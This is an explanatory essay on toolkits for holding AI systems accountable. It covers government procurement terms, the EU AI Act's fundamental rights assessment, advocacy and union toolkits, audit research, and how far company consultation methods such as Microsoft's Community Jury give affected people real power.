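A city that buys software to screen job applicants and a teenager who subscribes to a chatbot are both customers, but they need different tools. The city may be able to negotiate its contract, and it will use the software on other people. The teenager accepts the company's standard terms and mostly uses the chatbot herself. In procurement, the customer is an organisation like the city.

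Governments often buy their AI. In the Canadian register, outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems, and departments built 43.3% themselves. The toolkits that *Putting AI ethics to work* covers reflect this to some extent, since five of its 16 impact assessment tools concern procurement.

San Francisco's Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, first released in 2018, is an early tool that a city could use when considering a purchase. Officials work through one set of questions to rate an algorithm's risks and another to choose ways of managing them. This is a reasonable way to organise a discussion, but officials may not know where the data came from or how well the model performs if a vendor built the system.

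The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies started by the city of San José, California, publishes a fact sheet for AI vendors to complete. It has fields for the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, bias, and the conditions in which it works well or badly. The sheet resembles a model card and is written for the vendor's staff, and the buyer can decline to buy if the answers are poor.

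Suppose a city asks a vendor about its hiring screen, and the vendor reports that the screen selected women at 0.90 times the rate of men. The city should find out which jobs the test covered, where the applicants came from, and how many of them the screen shortlisted. It could also ask for a trial on the applications it received last year. If the screen shortlists 60 of 300 men and 24 of 200 women, the rates are 0.20 and 0.12, and the ratio is 0.60. The vendor may have reported its figure accurately, but it came from a test on different applicants for different jobs.

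Canada's peer review guide suggests other documents to request, covering the alternatives the developers tested, any problems with the data, the results of bias tests, and licence terms that restrict access to the model. If a system comes from an outside supplier, the department has to make sure these documents are available. This is much easier before the department signs the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

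### Contract terms and the right to leave

A completed fact sheet describes the product as it was on the day the sheet was filled in, so the contract has to cover what happens afterwards, such as an update to a hiring tool that changes who gets an interview.

Canada's directive deals with this by setting terms for software used under a proprietary licence. The department must receive and keep every released version. An applicant might complain in March about a rejection in January, after the vendor has replaced the model in February, and without the January version an investigator would be testing the wrong software. The government must also retain the right to access and test the system when a particular audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to let outsiders examine it. The Secretariat also recommends that departments get legal advice before buying, because a vendor's trade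 secrets could limit what they can test.

The European Union has model contract clauses that public buyers can adapt when they buy AI. A community of public buyers that works with the European Commission published an update in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses were developed from ones Amsterdam wrote for its own suppliers. In the full version, the supplier agrees to manage risks, check its data, keep technical records, help the buyer explain the system's decisions and accept audits. The clauses are voluntary and attach to a main contract, which has to settle matters such as payment and liability.

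The main contract should also say how the city can end it. For the hiring screen, it could let the city suspend the system if the selection-rate ratio falls below an agreed figure, and end the contract without a penalty if the vendor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days. The city would also need its applicants' data back in a usable form. Without these terms, the city might keep using a bad screen because replacing it would cost too much.

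A developer's own tools can't supply these things. A data scientist at the vendor can use Fairlearn to measure the gap between men and women, but she can't use it to give the city a refund, a copy of the January version or permission to bring in an auditor. She also can't use it to test the screen on the city's applicants unless the city provides the data. The city still depends on her work, because a right to inspect the system is of little use if nobody kept proper records while building it.

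### Small buyers

A large government can insist on terms that a small town can't. If a town of 8,000 people wants to change a standard contract, the vendor may decide the sale isn't worth its lawyers' time. The town probably has no data scientist to read the fact sheet or run a trial. Its only alternatives may be a few large companies with similar terms. Even Canada's federal government relies heavily on a small number of vendors, and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems on the register.

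Shared templates are a sensible response because if hundreds of agencies send the same fact sheet, the vendor can fill it in once and could lose many customers by refusing. Towns can also share trial results or buy together. These approaches should work best for products sold mainly to governments, such as software for assessing benefit claims. They will probably work less well for a general chatbot, because public agencies are a small part of its market. The templates don't show how often vendors give useful answers or accept the clauses.

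### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk AI on the companies that make the systems, but Article 27 requires some deployers to do their own assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, when they use most kinds of high-risk system. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

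A city that buys a hiring screen would therefore have to do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same screen would not, even though its applicants could suffer the same harm. The law protects the employer's applicants in other ways, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to think through how that particular employer will use the product.

The deployer has to describe six things before it first uses the system:

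- how it will use the system in its work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- what harm those people could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

For the hiring screen, the city would have to consider its own cut-off, its applicants and the recruiters who see the shortlist, none of which the vendor can fully know in advance. The city can build on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor, and on a data protection assessment that covers some of the same questions. It must then notify the authority that supervises the market. Article 27 doesn't require the city to publish the full assessment, so a rejected applicant may never see it.

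The Act assigns the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop an official questionnaire template. The duty was originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until as late as December 2, 2027, so the date in the 2024 law is no longer reliable.

The Government of the Netherlands (2024) reported on an early pilot of its own fundamental rights assessment for algorithms. The report recommended using the same terms as the AI Act, exploring how to align the Dutch assessment with the Act's, and explaining how the Dutch tool relates to the other assessments that officials have to complete. Without that explanation, officials who face several overlapping forms may copy the same paragraph into all of them. The report also suggested coordinating assessments when several municipalities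 use the same algorithm. This could save small towns a lot of work, although each would still need to consider its own residents and staff.

### What exists for consumers

Consumers have much less to work with. A person choosing a chatbot can't expect the company to fill in a fact sheet for her, so she usually has to rely on someone else's assessment.

Ratings are the most useful of these tools for customers. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews films and apps for families, also publishes risk ratings of AI products. In 2025 it judged AI companions (chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner) unsafe for anyone under 18. A parent can understand that rating without knowing how a language model works. Quality marks could help in the same way if they became common and buyers trusted the organisations that award them.

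The parent is an output reader, so she depends on what the reviewers chose to test. A rating for teenagers may not help an adult who wants to know whether a chatbot gives sound advice about debt. Ratings can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change the model behind an app overnight without changing the app's name.

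## Tools for advocates, workers and community groups

A few toolkits are for people who want to challenge an AI system they can't opt out of, and for those who help them. A driver can't opt out of a police camera that photographs her number plate the way a parent can cancel a chatbot subscription, because the police don't need her permission to use it. If she wants them to use it differently or take it down, she will probably need help from a civil rights group, a reporter or a lawyer. The users of these toolkits choose which system to examine and what to do with the answers, whereas a company that runs a consultation decides what to ask.

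The main example is the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit. The ACLU of Washington released it in May 2020 with the Critical Platform Studies Group, a team of three university researchers (ACLU of Washington, 2020).

### From state employees to advocates

*An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) came out of Seattle's unusual law on surveillance. The city passed an ordinance in 2013 and, after a campaign by the ACLU of Washington, a much stronger one in 2017. The 2017 ordinance requires the city to publish a list of its surveillance technologies, write an impact report on each, and hear from the public before the council decides whether to approve it.

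Earlier research by some of the toolkit's makers had found that the city staff who carried out the ordinance didn't think any of the technologies they dealt with were algorithmic, although several used machine learning to read text or recognise faces. The staff were focused on privacy and what data the technologies collected. Government employees seemed to need help, so in January 2019 the researchers proposed a tool for them, with a way of identifying algorithmic systems and a checklist of warning signs.

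*An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes how this plan changed. In June 2019 the researchers asked their main partner what its advocacy looked like and what would be useful to it. Based on the answers, they made organisers and activists the main audience. They also met members of Densho, which preserves the history of the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and of the Washington branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations. After learning how these groups worked, the researchers designed the toolkit for the public comment period, when residents can question officials about a technology.

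The partners also wanted less technical language. This caused some tension, because the data scientists advising the project preferred full and correct descriptions of techniques such as clustering, and community members found those descriptions overwhelming. In August the researchers paid three panels of activists to criticise a draft. The activists worked on racial justice, immigrants' rights and the rights of formerly incarcerated people. In response, the researchers shortened the toolkit and concentrated more on harm.

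An early version of the toolkit included an online demonstration of how face recognition results vary with skin tone. The makers worried that it would suggest they were aiming for more accurate face recognition, when accurate surveillance can also do harm. The demonstration isn't among the four parts of the released version.

This history is good evidence that partners can change a toolkit's audience as well as its wording. It doesn't show that advocates needed help more than officials did, because an advocacy group would naturally ask for a tool for advocates, and the city staff who couldn't recognise an algorithm still had that problem.

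### Trying the toolkit on a licence plate reader

The first part is a flowchart for deciding whether a technology is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Katell and colleagues use the example of a licence plate reader, a camera with software that reads number plates and compares them with a list. It looks like an ordinary camera, but the flowchart separates the two:

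| Question | Camera that only stores pictures | Licence plate reader |
|---|---|---|
| Does it record input data or respond to it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it make guesses, predictions or suggestions, or help people make them? | No | Yes, it works out the letters and numbers |
| Does it find patterns, or identify people, places or traits? | No | Yes, it picks out plates that the police want |
| Does it use other recorded data? | No | Yes, the list of wanted plates |
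| Likely result | Perhaps a surveillance tool, but probably not an automated decision system | Probably an automated decision system |

The makers kept the definition broad on purpose. Even an Excel spreadsheet can count if, for example, an agency uses its formulas to rank benefit claims. The definition will sometimes include harmless technology, but a narrower one might repeat the city staff's mistake.

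The questionnaire, the second part, has open questions for officials and vendors. Some are about errors. For the licence plate reader, a resident could use them like this:

- **Has anyone other than the manufacturer tested its accuracy?** Suppose the vendor claims 99% accuracy and the city's cameras read 20,000 plates a day. That leaves 200 wrong readings. If one in 100 of these happens to match a wanted plate, the police will get two false alerts a day.
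- **How will it perform here?** Some readers can't tell which state issued a plate, so they could confuse a driver from Arizona with one from Pennsylvania who has a similar number.
- **How do its users learn to recognise and correct errors?** The resident could ask whether officers check the plate themselves before they stop a car.

Other questions are about injustice that occurs when the system works as intended. If the list of wanted plates includes drivers with unpaid parking tickets, the police will stop more poor people, and in many cities more people from racial minorities, even if every reading is correct. Comparing error rates with a fairness library would not reveal this problem. The questionnaire also covers whether an agency will reuse the data for a new purpose, so the resident could ask whether immigration officers could search the records.

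The third part is a worksheet where users write down what the vendor and the government say a system is for and, separately, how someone could misuse it. The vendor might advertise a license plate reader as a way to find stolen cars, but the same cameras could record who parks near a mosque. The last part is a diagram of the toolkit's terms and how developers, agencies, databases and residents are connected.

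The partners wanted questions that were tough but that officials could answer. The makers also decided not to recommend a particular policy, such as a ban, so that each group could reach its own view. But the ACLU of Washington argues on its page for the questionnaire that people can refuse a system simply because its design makes it too intrusive or dangerous.

The toolkit's makers reduced the number of questions about privacy and data security because Seattle already had policies on both. This makes the toolkit less suitable for cities without such policies, where a group would have to add its own questions.

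### How it was tested

In June 2020 the ACLU of Washington ran a one-hour online workshop for its coalition of civil rights groups. The participants, who were new to the toolkit, tried it on three technologies: a tool for assessing defendants before trial, Clearview AI's face recognition app, and a contact-tracing app for COVID-19. The introduction to each part took less than a minute. Krafft and colleagues report that people with varied technical backgrounds could easily apply the toolkit, and that most found the questionnaire very useful for their policy work. Two people working on state campaigns said it would inform their advocacy.

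That suggests the materials are clear, but the participants belonged to a coalition that already worked on these issues, and the toolkit's makers were on the call. A tenants' association that finds the flowchart online won't have that help. The participants described what they planned to do, and Krafft and colleagues don't report any decision that changed as a result. The ACLU of Washington supported several surveillance bills in the state's 2021 session, including one on face surveillance, but it was already campaigning on the subject before the toolkit existed.

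### Guides for lawyers and investigators

AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability Policy Toolkit* (2018) is for legal and policy advocates. It includes a list of systems that governments use, a reading list, and answers to questions advocates may hear, such as whether computers are infallible. The Seattle team drew on this toolkit, according to the University of Washington's eScience Institute.

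Its most practical part is a sample public records request with 13 items, written as a letter from a state branch of the ACLU. A lawyer could use it to ask for the licence plate reader's manual, the data the software learned from, any tests for bias, the vendor contract, and records of public meetings before the purchase. One item covers the agency's rules on sharing data with outsiders, and another covers which outsiders have actually had access. Both are necessary because a police department could have a strict rule and break it.

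AI Now also explains what can go wrong. An official may reject a request that is too broad, so the letter should include examples of the records it seeks. If the vendor holds the records, the agency may reply that it has none, and the advocate will have to appeal. The source code may also be less useful than expected, because a machine learning system's rules come mostly from its training data.

The toolkit ends with terms for government contracts. Under one of them, the vendor promises not to sue anyone who tests the system for bias, even under trade secret or anti-hacking law. This would be useful to outside researchers, but only the agency and the vendor can sign the contract, so advocates have to persuade the agency to ask for this term.

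The two toolkits therefore suit different people. A resident can use the Seattle questionnaire at a public meeting right away. AI Now's records request could produce much better evidence, but it requires someone who knows the state's law and can wait months for a reply.

Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) is for civil society organisations, journalists and community groups that want to challenge governments' use of algorithms. It covers a whole investigation, from choosing a system to going to court. Amnesty uses human rights law as well as ethics because states have already accepted duties under treaties. A welfare claimant can then argue that the government is breaking an existing rule, which is a stronger argument than asking it to adopt a new principle.

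The toolkit explains how to test a system with different amounts of access, using investigations by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports:

- **Code, model and data:** In Rotterdam, reporters obtained nearly everything behind a welfare algorithm and tested it directly.
- **Code but not data:** In France, they rebuilt a welfare agency's risk-scoring system, then ran it on public demographic data and on invented profiles of claimants.
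- **Results only:** In Sweden, they analysed the outcomes of the social insurance agency's system without seeing how it worked.

Testing a system from its results alone requires a comparison group. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 10,000 people born in the country and 10,000 born abroad, and its system flags 400 of the first group and 800 of the second for fraud checks. The agency could reply that people born abroad make more false claims, and investigators couldn't rule that out from the flags alone. They could if the agency also checked some claims at random and found problems in 5% of those from each group.

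Amnesty acknowledges that this takes a lot of work. Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests in the early stages of its series on welfare systems. Most audits need someone who knows statistics and programming, and Amnesty advises groups without such a person to find a partner. It adds that a campaign doesn't always need a long investigation. In some countries, even asking for information can be dangerous, and Amnesty tells users to stop if they can't reduce the risk enough.

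Some material is also meant for reporters with no technical training. Participants in *Uncovering AI's Human Cost*, a webinar from the investigative journalism network GIJN, recommended looking into data centres, their energy and water use, and the hidden labour AI depends on. Reporters can do much of this work without access to a model.

### Guides for unions

Workers can have an advantage over other affected people because their union may already have a contract with the organisation that uses the AI. *No AI Without Us!* (Gallegos and Ten Berge, 2025) is a bargaining toolkit for dockworkers' unions at the Port of Rotterdam. It advises unions to get a written right to consultation before the employer introduces AI, and a budget for their own experts. The union should then ask what the system is for, and should not discuss consent until the employer can explain this clearly.

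The toolkit also lists "red lines". Some are absolute, such as no tracking of workers' emotions. Others set conditions. For example, an employer could automate crane driving only after consulting the union and reaching an agreement.

Gallegos and Ten Berge pay particular attention to data. A crane's sensors record how a skilled driver works, and the company could use the records to train a system that replaces the driver. They argue that producing this data is work, so the union should bargain for workers to be paid for it. They also warn that a company may collect data for one purpose and use it for another, for example by tracking vehicles to plan routes and later using the data to discipline drivers for small delays. In Sweden, a union and a mining company agreed to limit the use of workers' data to safety and ban its use for discipline or performance evaluation.

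The Rotterdam unions can rely on strong laws. A Dutch works council, which represents a company's employees, has a right to be consulted about major new technology and can approve or reject systems that monitor staff. Unions elsewhere could ask the same questions but might have less power to insist on answers. Gallegos and Ten Berge describe some of their proposals as deliberately bold.

Other union guides are mostly collections of contract language. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) gathers technology clauses from more than 175 US agreements, after a review of over 500 contracts. Kresge intended the inventory to inform unions rather than supply model language, but AAUP's *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* (2026) reprints some of the clauses as samples for university staff to adapt. This is reasonable, since an employer will find it harder to call a clause unrealistic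 if another employer has signed it. But a clause about tracking warehouse workers may need many changes before it protects a lecturer whose university uses software to mark essays.

A union also has to know whether AI is in use, so the Canadian public employees' union CUPE tells local branches to begin by asking members whether their workplace already uses it. The New Zealand union federation NZCTU adds a section on existing health and safety practices, which could help workers whose contracts don't mention AI.

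### Many tools for evaluation, few for what follows

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, looked at what is available to people who audit AI systems, including auditors inside companies as well as journalists, academics and campaigners outside them. They collected 390 tools and held 27 interviews with 35 people from 24 organisations. They sorted the tools by the part of an audit that each one supports:

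| Part of the audit | Tools |
|---|---|
| Setting and managing standards | 184 |
| Analysing performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Getting access through the system's operator | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The numbers add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools support several parts. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher numbers for most parts. By either count, there are about five times as many tools for standards and performance as for discovering harms, advocacy and communication combined.

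Some tools, such as the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, help people discover harms. Others support advocacy. Para is an app that helps delivery and ride-hailing drivers avoid bad offers, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub is a place for people fighting algorithmic cuts to benefits to share resources.

The shortage is probably real, because the researchers searched further in the categories where they had found few examples. But they searched mainly in English and stopped in September 2023, so they missed Amnesty's toolkit and the recent union guides. A count can also exaggerate the problem, because one good hub for benefits lawyers might be more useful than 20 more statements of principle, of which the collection already had 75.

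The interviews suggest that even the data tools leave auditors with a lot to do. A journalist said programs for collecting data from websites usually need customising and "break all the time". A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant. Some companies give auditors controlled access but may want to know the purpose of a study first, which could let the companies influence the result. The journalist preferred to study outputs from outside, because those are what affect people.

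### What code can't supply

Auditors outside a company or agency first need records, and they may have to go to court for them. In September 2020 Amnesty asked the New York Police Department for records of its surveillance of that year's Black Lives Matter protests, including its use of face recognition. The police refused and then rejected an appeal. Amnesty and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, sued in July 2021. In August 2022 a court ordered the police to disclose thousands of records. By the end of 2025 Amnesty had received nearly 2,700 documents.

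Software helped with this campaign. More than 7,000 volunteers used Amnesty's online platform and street photographs to map cameras that could support face recognition. They found that people in areas with more stop-and-frisk searches were more exposed to the cameras. Amnesty submitted the results to the court, but the volunteers had no power to order the police to release anything.

Getting a court to rule on a system also requires legal standing, the right to bring a particular case. After reporters found that the Swedish system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, the country's discrimination ombudsman publicly asked for a suitable case, because a statistical finding about thousands of claimants wasn't enough on its own. In France, Amnesty and 14 other organisations asked the highest administrative court to have the welfare agency's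 risk-scoring system withdrawn, a challenge few neighbourhood groups could bring alone.

Auditors may also need protection from legal action. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Some of the auditors that Ojewale and colleagues interviewed feared the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which breaking a website's terms of service might be a crime. A journalist complained about "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground".

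All of this takes time and money. The Seattle team needed funding from the ACLU and a university programme just to make its toolkit, and never found the money to translate it, which is a serious gap for a toolkit that immigrants' rights groups helped to design. Auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that a lack of funding could also limit what happened after an audit. One answer is for employers to pay for a union's experts, as the Rotterdam dockworkers demanded, but this would not help a rejected benefits claimant, who has no employer to ask.

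### When outside scrutiny changed a system

The clearest case is in Sweden, where the data protection authority opened an investigation after Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings about the social insurance agency's system. According to Amnesty, the investigation led to the system being shut down. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation and advocated on the case, so it has a reason to emphasise the effect of outside pressure. Still, the order of events supports its account, and the regulator had a power that the reporters lacked.

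Ojewale and colleagues note that early outside audits of commercial face recognition and criminal risk assessment systems led to advocacy and, at times, changes to the systems. But good evidence of bias doesn't always persuade a company. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, which US courts used to predict reoffending, was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants than white defendants as future criminals. The developer rejected the findings and disputed the measure of bias. AI Now's toolkit could help an advocate follow this dispute, because it explains why two reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict.

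An arbitrator found that management at the news organisation Politico had broken its collective agreement with a union. The union had challenged AI products that produced inaccurate material without adequate editorial review or the safeguards it was entitled to negotiate, the trade site Allwork.Space reports. A bargaining guide can help a union write such an agreement, but this union won because management had already signed one.

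None of these accounts attributes the result to a toolkit. Amnesty's toolkit can't have helped in Sweden, because Amnesty published it after the investigation and used the investigation as an example. Seattle's stronger ordinance also came before the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, and without the ordinance residents would have had fewer chances to ask the toolkit's questions. A toolkit could save the next group much of the effort of working out how to challenge a system, but a guide based on successful investigations may also make success look more likely than it is. Denmark's benefits authority, for example, refused when Amnesty proposed a joint audit.

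## How companies' toolkits consult affected people

Some toolkits for product teams include instructions for staff to ask affected people for their views. This is a form of participation, which means involving people outside the development team in decisions about a system. It can be as weak as asking people for their opinions or as strong as giving them a vote or a veto.

Tenant-screening software, which reads an applicant's rental history and gives the landlord a score, is a good test of whether a company's toolkit leads it to consult affected people. The landlord is the customer, so the company has little commercial reason to talk to the applicant.

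### Community Jury

Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the article that launched Community Jury, recommends that the jurors who meet the product team represent the diversity of the community the technology will serve. Relevant factors include age, race, gender identity, introversion, and difficulties with speech, vision or mobility. The company sends engineers, designers, project managers and other experts who can answer detailed questions. A neutral moderator runs the session, which should last at least an hour and a half to three hours.

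In a session on tenant screening, the team would explain which records the software uses and how it turns them into a score. The tenants would ask questions, discuss their concerns and work on solutions with the team. One tenant might point out that the software counts an eviction case against a tenant even if the judge dismissed it.

Microsoft says this differs from a focus group because the jurors hear directly from the product team's experts, and the product's decision-makers hear directly from the jurors. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Responsible innovation toolkit*, calls the experts' part "expert testimony". The jurors therefore learn about the software mainly from people who want it to succeed. A tenants' lawyer could give them another view, but Microsoft's article doesn't tell the team to invite one.

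Despite the name, the jurors don't deliver a verdict. The article describes no vote and no one responsible for writing up the result. The company still decides what to build, and the method doesn't require it to tell the jurors what it did with their ideas.

Microsoft adapted the method from the citizens' jury, in which members of the public usually advise a government. Participedia's *Citizens' Jury* (2010) describes randomly selected jurors who write a report of recommendations, which are usually not binding. According to the Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries in Our Government*, a jury usually has 15 to 24 members, who receive a stipend, hear from various expert witnesses and produce their recommendations on the final day. A government can ignore that report too, but the jurors have at least written their conclusions in their own words, and a journalist can ask the government why it did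 nothing.

There is little public evidence of what Community Jury has changed. In the OECD's entry, the space for examples of its use is empty. Santa Clara University's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech*, which draws on a case study of Microsoft, presents the method as a way to build product teams' empathy for affected people. A newer overview from Microsoft includes Harms Modeling but not Community Jury, although the company's teams may still use both.

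### Harms Modeling

In Harms Modeling, a product team tries to work out who its product could hurt, and how. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* tells the team to start with the people involved, including the project's sponsors and builders, everyone it affects directly or indirectly, and marginalised groups. The indirect group can include bystanders, future generations and even historic buildings. The team then answers the same questions about customers and everyone else: what they value, how they should benefit, and how the technology could harm them. This is useful for tenant screening because it makes the team think about tenants as well as landlords.

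Next, the team writes statements of possible harm. Microsoft supplies four patterns, which for the screening software could produce these:

- **Intended use:** If a landlord uses the score to choose between applicants, a tenant with a dismissed eviction case could lose the flat.
- **Unintended use:** If a landlord uses the score to set deposits, poorer tenants could have to pay more.
- **System error:** If the software confuses two people with the same name, a landlord could reject one because of the other's debts.
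- **Misuse:** A violent former partner could pose as a landlord to find a tenant's address.

Microsoft's *Types of harm* has prompts to help teams identify harms, such as how people might rely on the technology to keep them safe. The team then considers each harm's severity, scale, probability and frequency, and rates its potential as low, moderate or high. In Microsoft's example table, loss of privacy is rated high and economic loss low.

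The ratings depend on who makes them. A product manager might rate a wrongful rejection as moderate because the tenant can apply for another flat. A tenant who has already paid five application fees and has to move out on Friday would probably disagree. But Microsoft allows one employee to do the whole exercise, though it prefers a group of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers, all of whom help build the product.

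Teams may consult affected people later. In a passage that Wong and colleagues quote, Microsoft tells teams to seek more information from the stakeholders they have identified as potentially harmed. This is good advice, but it can't help people the team has overlooked, who might include tenants who share a name.

The differences between the methods are easier to see side by side:

| | Citizens' jury | Community Jury | Harms Modeling |
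|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of the public | People the product may affect, and the product team | The product team, or one member of it |
| What they learn from | A variety of expert witnesses | The product team's experts | The team's own knowledge, with prompts |
| What they have to work out | What a public body should do | What concerns them and what might help | Who could suffer harm, and how |
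| Who writes the result | The jurors | Not assigned | The team |
| Who decides | Usually the public body | The company | The company |

### What the toolkits leave out

Microsoft's tools are typical. Wong and colleagues found that many of the 27 toolkits they studied call for contact with people outside the company, through user research, workshops or discussions, but that few explain how to do it.

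San Francisco's Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit is one of the few that mention power. Its first recommended safeguard is community engagement "on equal terms", which it explains as "aware of and accounting for power". Wong and colleagues reasonably ask who is supposed to do this accounting, and how. They also question the advice in Microsoft's Community Jury to "bring on a neutral user researcher", because Microsoft doesn't explain what would make a researcher neutral. A moderator paid by the company may try hard to be fair, but a tenant could still wonder whether it is safe to criticise the product in front of that moderator.

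Their criticism is a little too broad for Community Jury, which does advise on the mix of jurors, which staff should attend and how long a session should last. The criticism is much stronger on how to find people and what to do afterwards. A list of characteristics won't help the company find tenants whom its software has harmed, because many of them don't know the software exists, and the landlords, not the company, have their phone numbers. The method also doesn't specify who must respond, or by when, if the jurors object to the use of dismissed eviction cases.

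Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published four principles on participation in 2022, a year after Wong and colleagues collected their toolkits. The principles are that participation is labour and deserves recognition, that anyone running it must deal with unequal power, that it can take place at every stage of development, and that it should be part of a company's other work on responsible AI.

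These principles fill part of the gap. They treat power as a problem for the company to solve, and an employee can cite them to a manager who doesn't want to pay jurors. But they don't specify how much say the jurors should have. A company could pay tenants well, consult them early, treat them with respect and still count dismissed cases, because the principles are voluntary and the company makes the decision.

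### How often companies involve affected people

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the aims published guidance sets out for involving stakeholders with what companies do. They started with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations. Eight of the organisations are intergovernmental, six are government bodies, four belong to civil society, and eleven, such as Partnership on AI, have several kinds of member. They left out companies' own guidance, so the study doesn't cover tools such as Community Jury.

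They found five main benefits that the organisations expected:

- more power for affected people over decisions (26 organisations)
- a better understanding of the setting in which people will use a system (26)
- better anticipation of risks (22)
- more public understanding and trust (16)
- public scrutiny and monitoring of systems (15)

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most questions were about one system each respondent had worked on, so respondents had to describe what happened rather than what they thought should happen.

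Their reasons for involving people were mostly commercial. The most common were understanding stakeholders' needs (58%) and concerns (52%), making the system easier to use (48%) and meeting customers' expectations (41%). Only 28% chose meeting legal requirements, but on average they ranked it as their second most important reason. Just 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system affected, although this was one of the two most common aims in the guidance.

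Among outsiders, respondents most often involved end-users (58%), followed by experts in the system's subject (23%). While 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% involved the public. 32% said it affected people who didn't use it, and 11% involved those people.

Of the 130 people sampled, about 36 recognised that their systems affected the public, and about five involved the public. Even if all five were among the 36, only about one in seven of those who recognised an effect on the public involved it. For non-users, the figure is at most about one in three.

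The researchers also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. The evidence is weak for the public in particular, because with about five cases the test could have detected only a large difference.

Developers and senior managers usually decide whom to involve. When the researchers asked who set the scope, 44% of respondents named the development team, 35% the top executives and 35% the company's lawyers. Only 14% named an "ethics owner", an employee responsible for ethical issues, and 9% a user experience researcher, who studies how people experience a product. A toolkit written for user experience researchers may therefore reach someone who knows how to run a good discussion with tenants but can't add tenants to the list of people to consult.

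The interviews help explain the gap. Eight of the ten interviewees said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the possible damage to the company's reputation. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly all the interviewees saw themselves as mediators between the company and outsiders. They may well be right, but people who volunteer for an interview on this subject are likely to be more sympathetic to outsiders than their colleagues are.

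The sample was also mostly male and based in the UK, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected people with related skills, such as coding, and screened them with questions about their AI experience. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it. Kallina and colleagues argue that less interested practitioners may do even less, which seems likely. The gap between 28% and 4% is too wide to be due to chance, but 4% is a poor estimate for the industry as a whole, especially for companies outside the UK.

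### The ladder of participation

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, published a ladder in 1969 that ranks forms of participation by how much power people gain. She drew her examples from government programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, but the ladder also works for tenant screening:

| Rung | What it could mean for tenants |
|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | A tenants' organisation runs the screening system |
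| 7. Delegated power | Tenants hold a majority of votes on the main decisions, or a veto |
| 6. Partnership | Tenants and the company share decisions under agreed rules |
| 5. Placation | Two tenants join a committee on which eight employees can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | The company asks for tenants' views but doesn't promise to act on them |
| 3. Informing | The company explains how the score works |
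| 2. Therapy | The company treats tenants' complaints as a fault in the tenants, and offers them a course on improving their scores |
| 1. Manipulation | The company puts tenants on a powerless panel to advertise their support |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation, the middle three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She saw value in informing and consulting people, and considered informing them an important first step, but argued that people who are only heard have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say.

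Community Jury belongs on the fourth rung. Its joint work on solutions could lead to something like partnership if a company agreed to be bound by the result, but Microsoft's description doesn't require that. Harms Modeling reaches the fourth rung if the team also asks affected people for information, but it isn't on the ladder when a team does it alone. A model card that a tenant can read is on the third rung.

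Citizens' juries are usually on the fourth rung as well, because a government can reject their advice. Participedia rates them higher, as "collaborate", on a different scale of public participation. The two ratings are compatible if Participedia's describes how closely people work together and the ladder's describes who has the final say. A Dutch works council's right to reject systems that monitor staff is much stronger and belongs on the seventh rung.

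Academic projects don't seem to do much better than companies. Kallina and colleagues cite an analysis of 80 research articles about software made with outsiders' help. Most of the projects gave the outsiders no influence over the main objectives. Corbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed academic AI projects on Arnstein's ladder.

The ladder is a simplification, and Arnstein conceded that in real life there might be 150 rungs. It also measures only power, so it can't show whether the right people took part. A committee of tenants with good rental records could use a veto to protect a system that harms tenants with bad records. Not everyone wants more power, either. Many tenants would be happy to spend an evening explaining what is wrong with the software, but would not want to help run it every two weeks.

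### The debate over consultation

The practical reason to consult people is that a company can learn about a problem before it hurts anyone. If a juror mentions dismissed eviction cases while the team is still choosing its data, the team might need only an afternoon to leave those cases out. After launch, the company would have to correct scores that landlords had already acted on, and some tenants would have lost a flat.

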